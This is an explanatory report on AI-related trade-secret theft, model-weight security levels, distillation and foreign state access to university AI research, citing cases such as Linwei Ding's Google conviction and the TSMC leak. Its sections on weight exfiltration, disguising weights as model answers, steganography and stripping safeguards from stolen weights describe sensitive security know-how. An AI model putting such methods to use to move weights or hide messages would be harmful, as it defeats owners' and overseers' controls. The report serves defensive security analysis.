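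About three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google that Ding had presented Zhisuan at an investors' event in Beijing, where a slide contained a proposal to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Google cut off his access to its internal website within about an hour and found the uploads in its logs soon afterwards. On 6 January 2024, the day before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket, the FBI searched his house.

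The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, but the trial evidence suggests that the informant deserves most of the credit. Google's logs held enough information to reconstruct what Ding had done, but for 19 months nobody had a reason to look at them closely. When an investigator did have a reason, he accepted Ding's assurance instead of checking the badge records against the laptop's, which would have taken little effort.

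### Theft without espionage

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries a maximum sentence of 15 years, compared with 10 for stealing trade secrets, and requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai and his plans to work with two state-controlled organisations.

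Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. At an earlier hearing, he had said his main difficulty was the timing. Ding had finished uploading the files by spring 2023, but the evidence of his plans with state bodies dated from that September and October. Ding also downloaded the files to his own computer in December, when those plans existed, but the judge did not think prosecutors had presented the download to the jury as a theft. He let the trade-secret convictions stand, although he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

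On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), though Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts the fine at $25,000. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Prosecutors had offered no evidence that he sent the documents to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. A defence expert testified that nobody could plausibly rebuild all or part of Google's system from the 105 documents that prosecutors called trade secrets. Ding is appealing against his conviction.

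The US government also penalised his backers through sanctions, which do not require a jury. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three related partnerships under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reported that the sanctions bar Americans from investing in them or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds. MiraclePlus had hosted the Beijing event and taken a 7 per cent stake in Zhisuan. At the trial, however, prosecutors had said that Ding deceived MiraclePlus, among others. They said he had set up an email account in the name of a Google vice-president to give himself a reference. The two positions are compatible because the law also covers those who benefit from a theft, so an investor can apparently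 be sanctioned for backing a founder who misled it.

### Photographs of a screen at TSMC

In Taiwan, TSMC's secrets went to a supplier. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for a marketing job at Tokyo Electron Taiwan, whose Japanese parent makes chip-making equipment. He asked former colleagues how etching machines, which carve circuit patterns into silicon, performed in TSMC's new 2-nanometre process, to help his new employer win orders for TSMC's most advanced production lines.

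Domino Theory describes how they passed on the information, based on the court's summary of facts. In August 2023 an engineer opened a confidential file on his work laptop in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters and let Chen photograph the screen with his phone. Another did the same at home in May 2025. A third, Chen Wei-chieh, borrowed an unsuspecting colleague's password and sent pictures of files on the 14-angstrom process, the generation after 2 nanometres.

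Software that scans outgoing files cannot detect someone photographing a screen with a phone. TSMC noticed "abnormal access" to confidential files and went to the authorities in July 2025, according to *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026). Unlike Google, TSMC found its leak through its own monitoring, but this was 23 months after the first photographs, so it was no faster than Google.

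Taiwan's courts imposed much harsher sentences than the American judge. Chen Li-ming received ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh six, and the other two engineers three and two. The Supreme Court made the two longest sentences final on 30 July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. The court also fined Tokyo Electron Taiwan NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) for failing to supervise Chen Li-ming, but suspended the fine on condition that the company pay TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury NT$50 million.

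These were the first convictions under a 2022 law that protects "national core key technologies", a list that includes the manufacture of chips below 14 nanometres. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that the charges included using core technology outside Taiwan. The involvement of a foreign company was therefore enough, and prosecutors did not need to prove a link with a foreign government. The espionage case against Ding failed on that point. As a result, Chen got ten years and Ding less than one, although Chen took the secrets to try to sell more machines to the company that owned them, and Ding copied his employer's secrets while planning a business based on its technology.

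Tokyo Electron says that neither it nor its subsidiary was involved as an organisation. TSMC told the court that the secrets had not spread beyond the two companies, so the sentences reflect the risk of a wider leak more than any proven loss. They also reflect how the defendants behaved afterwards, since the two engineers with the shortest terms had confessed and obtained TSMC's written forgiveness.

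### Knowledge that leaves with the employee

In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell its software team about Google's internal library, then asked whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the rules covered documents, but not what a person knew after leaving the job. He was wrong to think that an employee may take any secret he remembers. But engineers are generally free to use their skills and experience at a new employer, and the boundary between experience and secrets is often unclear.

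*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, lists 44 ways to steal an "algorithmic insight". This is a technique or piece of know-how that materially improves an AI system. It can be spread across code, messages, test results and people's memories, and someone can pass it on in a few lines of code or a short conversation.

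Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, where each employee sees only the work they need to see. If Google had organised its internal website this way, Ding might have been unable to read about so many parts of its supercomputers. But compartmentalisation also means that researchers learn less from one another. To protect an insight from the most capable states, a company might also need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. Few researchers would accept such conditions if a competitor offered them normal ones. Even these measures would not cover methods that a company's staff publish or develop jointly with universities.

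### Five security levels for model weights

Model weights are in some ways easier to guard than know-how, because they are enormous files that few employees need to copy. RAND (2024) started from this point in building the framework that most discussions of weight security now follow. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, compiled 38 attack methods, and assessed which kinds of attacker could carry out each. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker a system at each level should be able to withstand.

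RAND's levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has the protections of SL1 and SL2. The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on US government standards for rooms that hold classified intelligence and for shielding equipment against radio eavesdropping, which suggests how demanding the top level is.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Examples of what the level adds |
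|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
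| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection comparable to that of classified government facilities |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in the attacker's effort. RAND assumes that leading states can run an SL4-type operation more than 100 times a year. An SL5-type operation is rare and may involve a dedicated team that develops methods for a single target.

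RAND's security levels don't address insiders until SL3. A company at SL2 could therefore keep out most professional hackers and still have no real defence against an employee like Ding. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks at that level, and its experts, who disagreed about much else, largely agreed that defending against insiders deserves significant effort.

RAND describes its lists of measures as a starting point, not a standard for self-certification. A company might implement every measure on the SL3 list and still leave one badly configured server open. The framework also assumes a foreign attacker. A company would find it much harder to protect weights from its own government, which can openly send people into the company's offices.

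### How the main protections work

The simplest measure is to keep few copies of a model, because every copy needs guarding and a company loses control of those it gives away. Once people have downloaded a leaked model, nobody can recall it. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, of this happening to one of the best models of its time. The certain case was Meta's Llama, a copy of which appeared online in 2023 while Meta was sharing it with selected researchers. The arguable one was a model from the French company Mistral.

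A company can also let staff use the weights without being able to copy them. A researcher may need to ask the model questions or train it further, but rarely needs the raw file. At SL3, authorised staff work through software that offers only a few simple operations, and a second person must approve more sensitive actions. Requiring approval would stop a lone employee from exporting the weights, but not two who cooperate. It also works only if the approval comes from the right person. In the TSMC case, an engineer got into the database with someone else's password.

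Limits on outgoing data take advantage of the size of the file. RAND estimated in 2024 that leading models took up terabytes. For a file of 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits:

copying time = 8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ outgoing bits per second

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

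A thief who can compress the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, needs a quarter of the time to transfer it. RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit at SL4, because an intruder who controls a server can change its software settings.

But a company that sells access to its model has to send answers out to customers. Suppose a service sends a million words a second, at about six bytes each. That is 48 megabits per second, enough to carry the whole terabyte in under two days if an intruder could disguise pieces of the weights as answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would really have produced the answers that leave a server. If such checks reduced the hidden data to 1 per cent of the traffic, the same theft would take more than six months. The checks are meant to slow covert copying from minutes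 or hours to days or years, which would give the company time to notice.

Confidential computing protects the weights while a chip is using them. They stay encrypted in storage and on the network, and the processor decrypts them only inside a protected area that the server's operator cannot read. Before the machine receives the decryption key, it must prove with a cryptographic signature that it is running approved software. Confidential computing is especially useful when a company runs its model in someone else's data centre. But the protection is only as strong as the hardware, and Tee and Happel's doubts about whether Nvidia's chips can keep their keys from an attacker with a laboratory apply here too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests building dedicated hardware to guard weights where existing protected areas are not secure enough.

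Companies can also vet their staff, but a check at hiring has limited value. Google hired Ding in 2019, but it was August 2020 before he began talking to the Chinese recruiter who later introduced him to Rongshu. His later behaviour gave better clues, including unusual uploads, an undisclosed job, and a badge and laptop on different continents. Screening for links to China would not have helped TSMC, because its secrets went to a Japanese company. Such screening would also burden many employees who have done nothing wrong, including some the company might rely on to report suspicious behaviour by others.

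### How secure are the leading laboratories?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to protecting their model weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders (roughly SL3), while others had made no public commitment. According to the report, some of the necessary work, such as securing buildings and hardware supply chains, is likely to take years.

Anthropic's policy is among the more specific. Under its "ASL-3 Security Standard", quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic aims to be "highly protected" against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Like RAND's SL3, the standard covers criminals and insiders but not a state that singles the company out. Anthropic said it expected to need a higher standard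 that protects against theft by states, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically.

The assessment graded companies on whether they set measurable security thresholds for each level of risk. It gave Anthropic 10 per cent because its policy offered only a vague estimate of the resources it would devote to security. The grade was for the written policy, and nobody tried to break in, so a company could score poorly and have strong defences, or the reverse. Companies also have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences, which makes their claims hard for outsiders to check.

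The *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It presumably excludes the Llama leak because the developer had willingly shared the copies that leaked. The absence of known thefts suggests that ordinary criminals have not stolen weights, since they would probably try to sell or publish them. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence agencies. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

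*AI Security Priorities* points out that many safeguards against misuse are part of a model's weights, and that a thief with the file could strip them out and distribute an unrestricted version.

### The end of the export classification for weights

The rescinded classification for model weights, 4E091, was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would also have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after objections from industry and allied countries. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips when it formally removed most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule.

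The loss of 4E091 mainly affects lawful transfers, since thieves would not have applied for a licence. Under 4E091, a company would have needed permission to move the weights of a top closed model to certain foreign data centres, and BIS could have asked how the data centre would protect them. Restrictions on particular users and uses can still apply, but there is no longer a licence requirement based on the weights themselves. For now, the security of these weights depends mostly on the companies' own judgement.

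Supporters of the repeal can reply that the classification would have burdened companies that were already careful without addressing open-weight models, which anyone can download. An export rule is also an awkward way to improve security inside the United States, where much of the risk lies. Congress or BIS could instead require laboratories to meet a given security level, though inspectors would need the expertise to verify compliance.

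### Distillation

Distillation requires no break-in at all. The developer of a weaker "student" model gets access to a stronger "teacher" model, often by paying for it like any other customer, and then typically works as follows:

1. It prepares a large number of questions in areas where it wants the student to improve, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It discards poor answers, for instance by running the teacher's programs and keeping only those that work.
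4. It trains the student on the rest, adjusting its weights so that each successive word of the teacher's answer becomes more probable.

A student model learns more from each answer if it also receives the probabilities the teacher model assigned to other words. A company can withhold those probabilities and the teacher's intermediate reasoning, but it has to provide the answers to keep its customers.

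Distillation can also be cheap. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A million answers of a thousand tokens each would come to a billion tokens:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $0.005 = $5,000

Even if customers paid 100 times that cost, they would spend $500,000, compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. This comparison overstates the savings from distillation, because the student model needs its own expensive pretraining before it can learn much from the teacher's answers.

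RAND's 38 methods of attack include distillation and "model extraction", an attempt to work out the weights themselves. Its SL3 measures include blocking suspicious queries and limiting how many queries each customer can send. If the limit were 1,000 a day, one account would need nearly three years to collect a million answers, but 1,000 accounts could do it in a day. The company therefore has to recognise that the accounts are working together, perhaps from shared payment details or from questions that follow the same template. If it is too strict, it will block honest customers who send many similar questions, such as a firm that uses the model to sort documents.

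Companies benefit from pooling information about suspicious accounts, because a customer blocked by one can move to another. The Next Web reported that in 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The government may know who is behind an intermediary when the company sees only a name and a credit card. But intelligence sharing gives the companies no new legal power over a developer in China, and it does little for smaller American developers outside the arrangement.

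### How much does a student learn?

A student model improves most in the subjects its developer asked the teacher model about. A million answers about programming can greatly improve its programming but leave its knowledge of medicine almost unchanged. The student can also pick up the teacher's tone and format more easily than the teacher's ability to solve new problems, so it may seem more capable in conversation than it is. Distillation does not reveal how the teacher's developers trained it, which data they used or what they plan to do next. A company that relied entirely on distillation would have to wait for each new American model before it could improve its own.

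Few developers would rely entirely on distillation. A capable laboratory can use another model's answers to get past a difficult stage, then continue with its own training and automatic tests of whether answers are right. Its model can then outperform the other one in some areas. It is therefore hard to tell how much of any Chinese model's performance comes from distillation. A model can score close to an American rival because its developer copied answers, because its developer has good researchers and enough chips, or both.

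Z.AI's GLM-5.5 was delayed partly because American defences against distillation had improved. This suggests that training on American models' answers was useful to Z.AI and that the defences have some effect. But this is only one model from one company, and while the delay shows that distillation saved time, it doesn't show that Z.AI needed it.

The two kinds of control reinforce each other. A developer needs chips to train a student model on the answers it collects, so a chip shortage limits what it can do with them. The shortage also gives it more reason to copy, because training on good answers gets more out of each hour of computing.

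### Theft, breach of contract or normal practice?

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and the licences of some open-weight models allow anyone to distil them. The practice becomes contentious when a company distils a competitor's model without permission.

Customers who use a model's answers to build a competing model are usually in breach of contract, because the big American developers' terms of service forbid it. A customer that opens accounts under false names, or hides that it is in a country the developer does not serve, breaks further terms. But the developer first has to prove who was behind the accounts, and an American court's judgment may be hard to enforce against a firm with no assets in the United States. In practice, developers usually close the accounts, but by then the customer already has the answers.

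Whether distillation is also theft is less clear. US trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, which includes buying a competitor's product and studying it to learn how it works. A developer accused of distillation could argue that it did only this, and that answers sold to millions of customers are not secret. The company could reply that using false accounts is misrepresentation, which the law treats as an improper way to obtain a secret. It would still have to identify the secret. Since customers see the answers they ask for, the company would probably have to argue that the secret is the model's abilities as a whole, which nobody could learn from a normal number of questions.

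Copyright offers the companies little more help, because US law generally does not protect text without a human author. American developers' complaints about copying are also awkward, since they trained their own models on vast amounts of other people's writing, often without asking. They can fairly answer that reading public web pages differs from using false accounts to evade a ban, but many of the writers who have sued them would not think that difference settles the matter.

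## How do foreign states reach AI research in universities?

On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned universities about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), a research funder. It was the first espionage alert MI5 had independently made public, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026), a Reuters story. MI5 said the institute had "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and existed mainly to fund academic research that makes the ministry better at spying. More than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to its projects. Their topics included AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding a message inside an ordinary file or object).

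Spies can use steganography to hide messages in ordinary files such as photographs. A digital photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million colour values. Changing only the last binary digit of each value makes no visible difference but can store three million bits, or roughly 60,000 words of text. Statistical tests can detect this crude method, so researchers now use AI both to hide messages better and to find them.

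The Chinese embassy in London called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated". Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, because proof of CGTRI's real purpose would probably come from secret intelligence. Some public evidence fits MI5's account. CGTRI belongs to a state-owned conglomerate, according to Times Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026). Simpson's *Sheffield professor collaborated on work funded by a front for Chinese intelligence* (2026) reports that a Sheffield professor collaborated on three papers funded by CGTRI. The cybersecurity company Recorded Future (2025) had described a different institute, BIETA, which has ties to the same ministry, studies steganography and probably benefits from contact with foreign academics. This example makes the alleged arrangement plausible, but it isn't evidence about CGTRI.

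Reports differ on how much the British academics knew. Times Higher Education wrote that they had contributed "unknowingly". According to Jones (2026), in *MI5 tells universities to review ties to China-linked research funder*, the alert was more guarded. MI5 accepted that many had acted in good faith and said that some might not have realised the institute was paying. China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, describes grants to academics and says some also received Chinese honours. An academic who took a grant directly would have known the institute's name, though not necessarily whom it served. The same summary says MI5 believes it has clear evidence that sensitive information reached Chinese intelligence.

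### Paying for research

An intelligence service can hide its involvement by funding a foreign academic's collaborator instead of the academic. For example, an institute linked to the service might give a grant to a professor at a Chinese university, who then asks a British specialist to help train a model that detects hidden messages. The specialist draws a British salary and corresponds only with the Chinese university. The institute's name may first appear in the acknowledgements of the finished paper, if it appears at all.

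MI5 therefore advised academics to find out who ultimately funds any joint work with Chinese institutions. Many will struggle to do so. Britain has no national database of international research collaborations, and a foreign partner's funding is very hard to trace, according to *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026), an article on the higher-education policy site Wonkhe.

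The funder of a sponsored project or joint laboratory is usually easy to identify. A company pays for staff or equipment, and in return it may get early access to the results, rights to use them, or places for its own engineers. *Foreign states could be stealing Cambridge research, warns MI5*, an article in the student newspaper Varsity, reported that Cambridge had accepted more than £26 million in research funding from Huawei and more than £2 million from BIACD, which it described as a leading Chinese maker of military drones. The university could have identified both funders with an internet search, so the question was whether it should have taken the money.

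Western governments sometimes fund their own universities' part in joint research with foreign state-linked laboratories. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) reports that MIT, Stanford and Oxford have collaborated extensively with Chinese AI laboratories that are part of the country's surveillance apparatus, and that the resulting papers repeatedly acknowledged American and British government funding. The foundation campaigns against authoritarian governments, and its objection is partly ethical, because research can help a police state without harming the security of the country that paid for it.

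### Recruiting people

Talent programmes offer scientists abroad a salary, a title or a laboratory in return for work in the sponsoring country. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, applied to one such government programme in Shanghai. Joining one is not necessarily illegal. The problems usually begin when a scientist hides the second job from an employer or funder, or promises to hand over results that belong to someone else. The Pentagon publishes a list of the programmes it considers malign, according to NC State's guide *Research Security*.

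Visiting scholars and students can pick up a laboratory's unpublished know-how. In a 2022 joint address with the FBI, MI5 said that more than 50 students with links to the Chinese military had left Britain after the government tightened its vetting. Their leaving doesn't show that they took anything, and MI5 said that most Chinese students benefited the country. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Securing American Innovation by Improving Research Security* cites a May 2025 investigation by the Stanford Review, a student publication, which concluded that China had systematically targeted Stanford University's research on critical technologies.

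Foreign agents also approach researchers online. They may pose as recruiters or consultants, pay for a harmless report based on public information, and then ask for information that isn't public. MI5's director-general said suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain, some of them on LinkedIn, according to City AM's *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk*. That figure includes people in all kinds of jobs, and an approach may fail. In June 2026 security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning about such recruitment. China's embassy in London called the warning "malicious slander". At least one academic has been convicted. An Estonian court found a maritime scientist who worked with NATO guilty of passing information to Chinese handlers who had claimed to represent a think tank.

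### Breaking in

A state that cannot recruit anyone at a university can attack its network. In 2018 a sophisticated attacker broke into the Australian National University's network and sought sensitive academic and personal data, not research data. Times Higher Education's *Educating academics will ease UK universities’ foreign influence crisis* uses the case to correct academics who think they have nothing left to steal once their papers are public. Personal records can show who is likely to become an important scientist, and perhaps who has debts or relatives abroad, which would help a recruiter choose whom to approach.

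### Crimes and unwelcome partnerships

Hacking a university and knowingly passing protected information to a foreign intelligence service are crimes in all the countries discussed here, and sharing controlled technology without a licence is also illegal. But writing a publishable paper with a Chinese military university has generally been lawful if the researchers met their grant conditions. The US House Select Committee on the CCP complained in *Fox in the Henhouse* that researchers with Pentagon funding could, in many cases, still collaborate with organisations on the Entity List. The fundamental research exclusion from export controls usually covers such work.

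Funders are now closing this gap. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) plans to stop its grants from supporting work with restricted foreign entities, according to AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026). Peck (2026) reports in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that the Pentagon has ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money. An ongoing partnership can therefore put a university's funding at risk even if it was lawful when it began.

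MI5's alert had a similar effect in Britain. *'Imaginary and purely fabricated'* (Stan, 2026) explains that section 3 of the National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to do something likely to give material help to a foreign intelligence service, if the person knows this or "ought reasonably to know" it. The maximum sentence is 14 years. Section 17 makes it an offence to obtain a material benefit from such a service. Wonkhe points out that, since the alert, an academic can no longer credibly argue that nobody outside government knew what CGTRI was.

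Suppose that a researcher in Leeds is helping a Chinese university to build a steganography model, and CGTRI is paying for the project:

| Situation | Likely position under section 3 |
|---|---|
| Before the alert, she has no sign that the institute is involved | Probably no offence, because she could not reasonably have known |
| Before the alert, she knows the institute is paying but not whom it serves | Probably no offence, unless something else should have warned her |
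| After the alert, she checks the funding and stops work | Probably no offence |
| After the alert, she continues without checking | She risks prosecution, because a reasonable person would have checked |

ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026) reported that the UK security minister, Dan Jarvis, had written to university heads to make sure their staff would "end all arrangements" with the institute.

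### Pressure and censorship

Some foreign interference is meant to stop research. In the best-documented British case, Chinese officials pressured Sheffield Hallam University over its research on forced labour in China. *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, says the pressure reportedly began around 2022. The authorities blocked the university's website in China, which made it harder to recruit Chinese students, and Ministry of State Security staff visited its Shanghai office. In April 2024, three Chinese officials threatened employees and demanded that the university halt the project, according to *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security* (2025), a RUSI commentary republished by Wired-Gov. Someone also interfered with the university's computer systems and apparently tried to get into online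 meetings. The university halted the work for a time.

The officials could stop the research without stealing any data, because they could threaten the university's staff in China and its income from Chinese students. The university then stopped the research itself. RUSI insists that universities remain primarily responsible for protecting academic independence, even under this kind of pressure. A student's complaint about a lecture is different from a threat by a state official, but a university that fears for its income may respond to both in the same way.

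Self-censorship is harder to detect because a researcher who expects trouble may choose another subject before anyone makes a threat, leaving no incident to report. Donaldson (2026) reports in *MI5 issues major warning to British universities over threat from China* that in February 2026 the heads of MI5 and the National Cyber Security Centre briefed leaders from more than 70 institutions on attempts by hostile states to "shape research and teaching content". The Sheffield Hallam project was not about AI, but a study of how Chinese police use facial recognition would be an obvious target for the same tactics.

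### How common are risky ties?

The broadest measurement comes from Digital Science, a research technology company. For a report published in October 2026, Xueying Han examined more than 3 million papers from 2016 to 2025 that acknowledged US federal funding. The papers covered about 1.9 million researchers with American affiliations. Han compared their affiliations with lists of restricted organisations kept by the United States and its allies.

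Among researchers who had been affiliated with both a restricted organisation and an American institution, 48.2 per cent held the American affiliation for 24 months or less. That came to 14,549 people over the decade, which allows a rough estimate of the whole group:

14,549 ÷ 0.482 ≈ 30,200 researchers

30,200 ÷ 1,900,000 ≈ 1.6 per cent

The headline figure is therefore about half of a small group. Digital Science itself calls overall exposure "modest and declining". It found that 2 per cent of researchers held both kinds of affiliation in the same year, and that the share of federally supported papers with a restricted affiliation fell by 30 per cent between 2018 and 2025.

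Han worries that disclosure rules may miss visitors' earlier ties, because their official affiliation during an American appointment is usually the host university. That is a real gap, but short stays are normal in science, since many postdoctoral contracts and exchange visits last two years or less. Publication records also date jobs imprecisely. Someone who spent four years at an American university but published in only one of those years could look like a short-term visitor, depending on how the analysis fills in the years without publications. Digital Science has a commercial interest too, because it sells research-security screening to governments through its Dimensions database.

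*Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (2026) looks more narrowly at federally funded research with Chinese defence laboratories. California Insider, apparently describing the same study in *Chinese Defense Labs Exploit Nearly $1 Billion in US Research Funds*, reported that more than 71 per cent of the money came from the National Science Foundation, mostly for theoretical and early-stage work. Researchers at ten federally funded centres affiliated with the Department of Energy had also worked with the laboratories. The study argues that these laboratories clearly intend to use the results in defence, so if the government accepts such partnerships, it is hard to see which ones it would refuse.

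The figure of nearly $1 billion refers to grants for American institutions, not payments to Chinese laboratories. If the total includes the full value of every grant that a joint paper acknowledged, a $5 million grant that supported 40 papers would count in full even if only one of them was a joint paper. The study also used Dimensions data, so it is not fully independent of Digital Science's findings.

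Counts of collaboration with Chinese defence researchers depend heavily on who counts as a defence researcher. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Containment Breach* includes military bodies, defence conglomerates, and the police and intelligence services. It also includes every university that China's defence-industry agency helps to administer, so a cancer specialist at one of them would count as well as a missile engineer. CEIAS, a Central European think tank, cites at least 80 British science and technology partnerships with Chinese universities that either appear on export-restriction lists or have links to espionage or cyberattacks. The figure doesn't separate these two groups, although a link to espionage is much more worrying than appearing on a country's export-restriction list.

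*Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US National Institutes of Health had received allegations about 691 scientists since 2017 and had contacted institutions in 271 cases since 2018. These figures are closer to evidence of misconduct than counts of affiliations are, but an allegation can be false, and the agency was reviewing compliance with its own rules in medical research.

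### Why a shared affiliation is not a leak

An affiliation shows where someone worked, but not what they knew, whether any of it was confidential, or whether they passed it on. A Chinese scientist who moves to Boston may list the old university and the new one on the same paper because the work began at one and finished at the other. Papers also appear months or years after the research, so an author may list an employer they had not yet joined when they did the work. The study of defence laboratories includes a warning that naming a person or institution does not imply a violation of any law.

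If one in every thousand of the roughly 30,200 researchers in Digital Science's group had leaked something, there would be about 30 leakers, and an investigator who treated the affiliation as proof would wrongly accuse more than 30,000 people. Nobody knows the true rate, but it would have to be very high before the affiliation alone justified an accusation. The US government's China Initiative, a campaign of investigations and prosecutions, had already cast suspicion on Chinese scholars in general.

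Affiliation searches can also miss the people who matter most, researchers secretly working for a foreign state, because they have no reason to disclose it on a paper. Such a search might also have missed CGTRI's British collaborators, because the institute was funding the research and did not have to employ any of the authors. Searching the acknowledgements for funders would have been more useful, but only after someone had worked out what the institute was.

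### Why AI research is exposed

AI researchers often share more than other scientists do, by publishing their code and model weights with their papers. A foreign laboratory that has the chips can often download the code and run it the same day. In many other fields, it would still have to rebuild the equipment described in the paper and learn to use it.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has warned that AI research is particularly vulnerable because of its sensitive data, its dual uses and the risk of reverse engineering. Digital Watch's *Turing Institute urges stronger AI research security* summarises the institute's proposals, which include standard risk assessments before researchers publish.

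Dual use makes those assessments difficult. In a common design for AI steganography, researchers train three neural networks together. The first hides a message in an image, the second recovers it, and the third tries to tell altered images from untouched ones. As the third improves, the first has to learn to hide messages better. A British academic could therefore build a detector for the police and, with the same code, help a spy agency evade it.

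A foreign intelligence service can benefit from funding university research even if the results will be public. As the funder, it can choose the question, so that skilled researchers work on its problem instead of their own. It may also see the results before publication, along with failed attempts left out of the paper, and it learns which foreign specialists are good and willing to help.

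## What must universities and researchers now do?

Governments seldom forbid researchers to work with foreign colleagues. More often they attach conditions to public grants, so a professor with private funding may be free to take on a partner that a federally funded colleague has to refuse. Visa, export and criminal law apply to both.

The American rules are the most detailed, and universities are already preparing for some that have not taken effect.

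| Duty | Who decides | What can follow a breach | Status in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose foreign jobs, money and other support | The funding agency | Rejected proposal, cancelled grant, ban on future funding | In force |
| Stay out of malign talent programmes | The researcher certifies, and the agency can check | Exclusion from the grant | In force |
| Screen partners against government lists | The university, before it certifies a proposal | Loss of the grant, damages for a false certification | In force for Pentagon money; announced by the National Science Foundation, start date unclear |
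| Submit sensitive projects to a security review | The funding agency | Refusal, or changes to the project | In force at several agencies |
| Vet visitors | The State Department for visas, BIS for export licences | Refused visa; fines or prison for an unlicensed release of technology | In force |
| Train senior researchers | The university provides it, and the agency requires it | Ineligible proposal | In force at five agencies |
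| Secure travel and computer networks | The university, which must certify its programme | Depends on rules still to come | Final guidelines pending in February 2026 |
| Obey laws on espionage, fraud and false statements | Prosecutors and courts | Fines or prison | In force |

### Disclosing foreign ties

Much of this system goes back to National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump issued in January 2021, in the last week of his first term. It required agencies to protect the research they fund from foreign governments. The Biden administration kept it and wrote the detailed guidance. A few weeks before the memorandum, Congress had passed a law requiring applicants to every federal research agency to disclose who else supports their work. According to COGR, an association of American research universities, researchers certify their own disclosures and the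 university certifies that it told them about this requirement.

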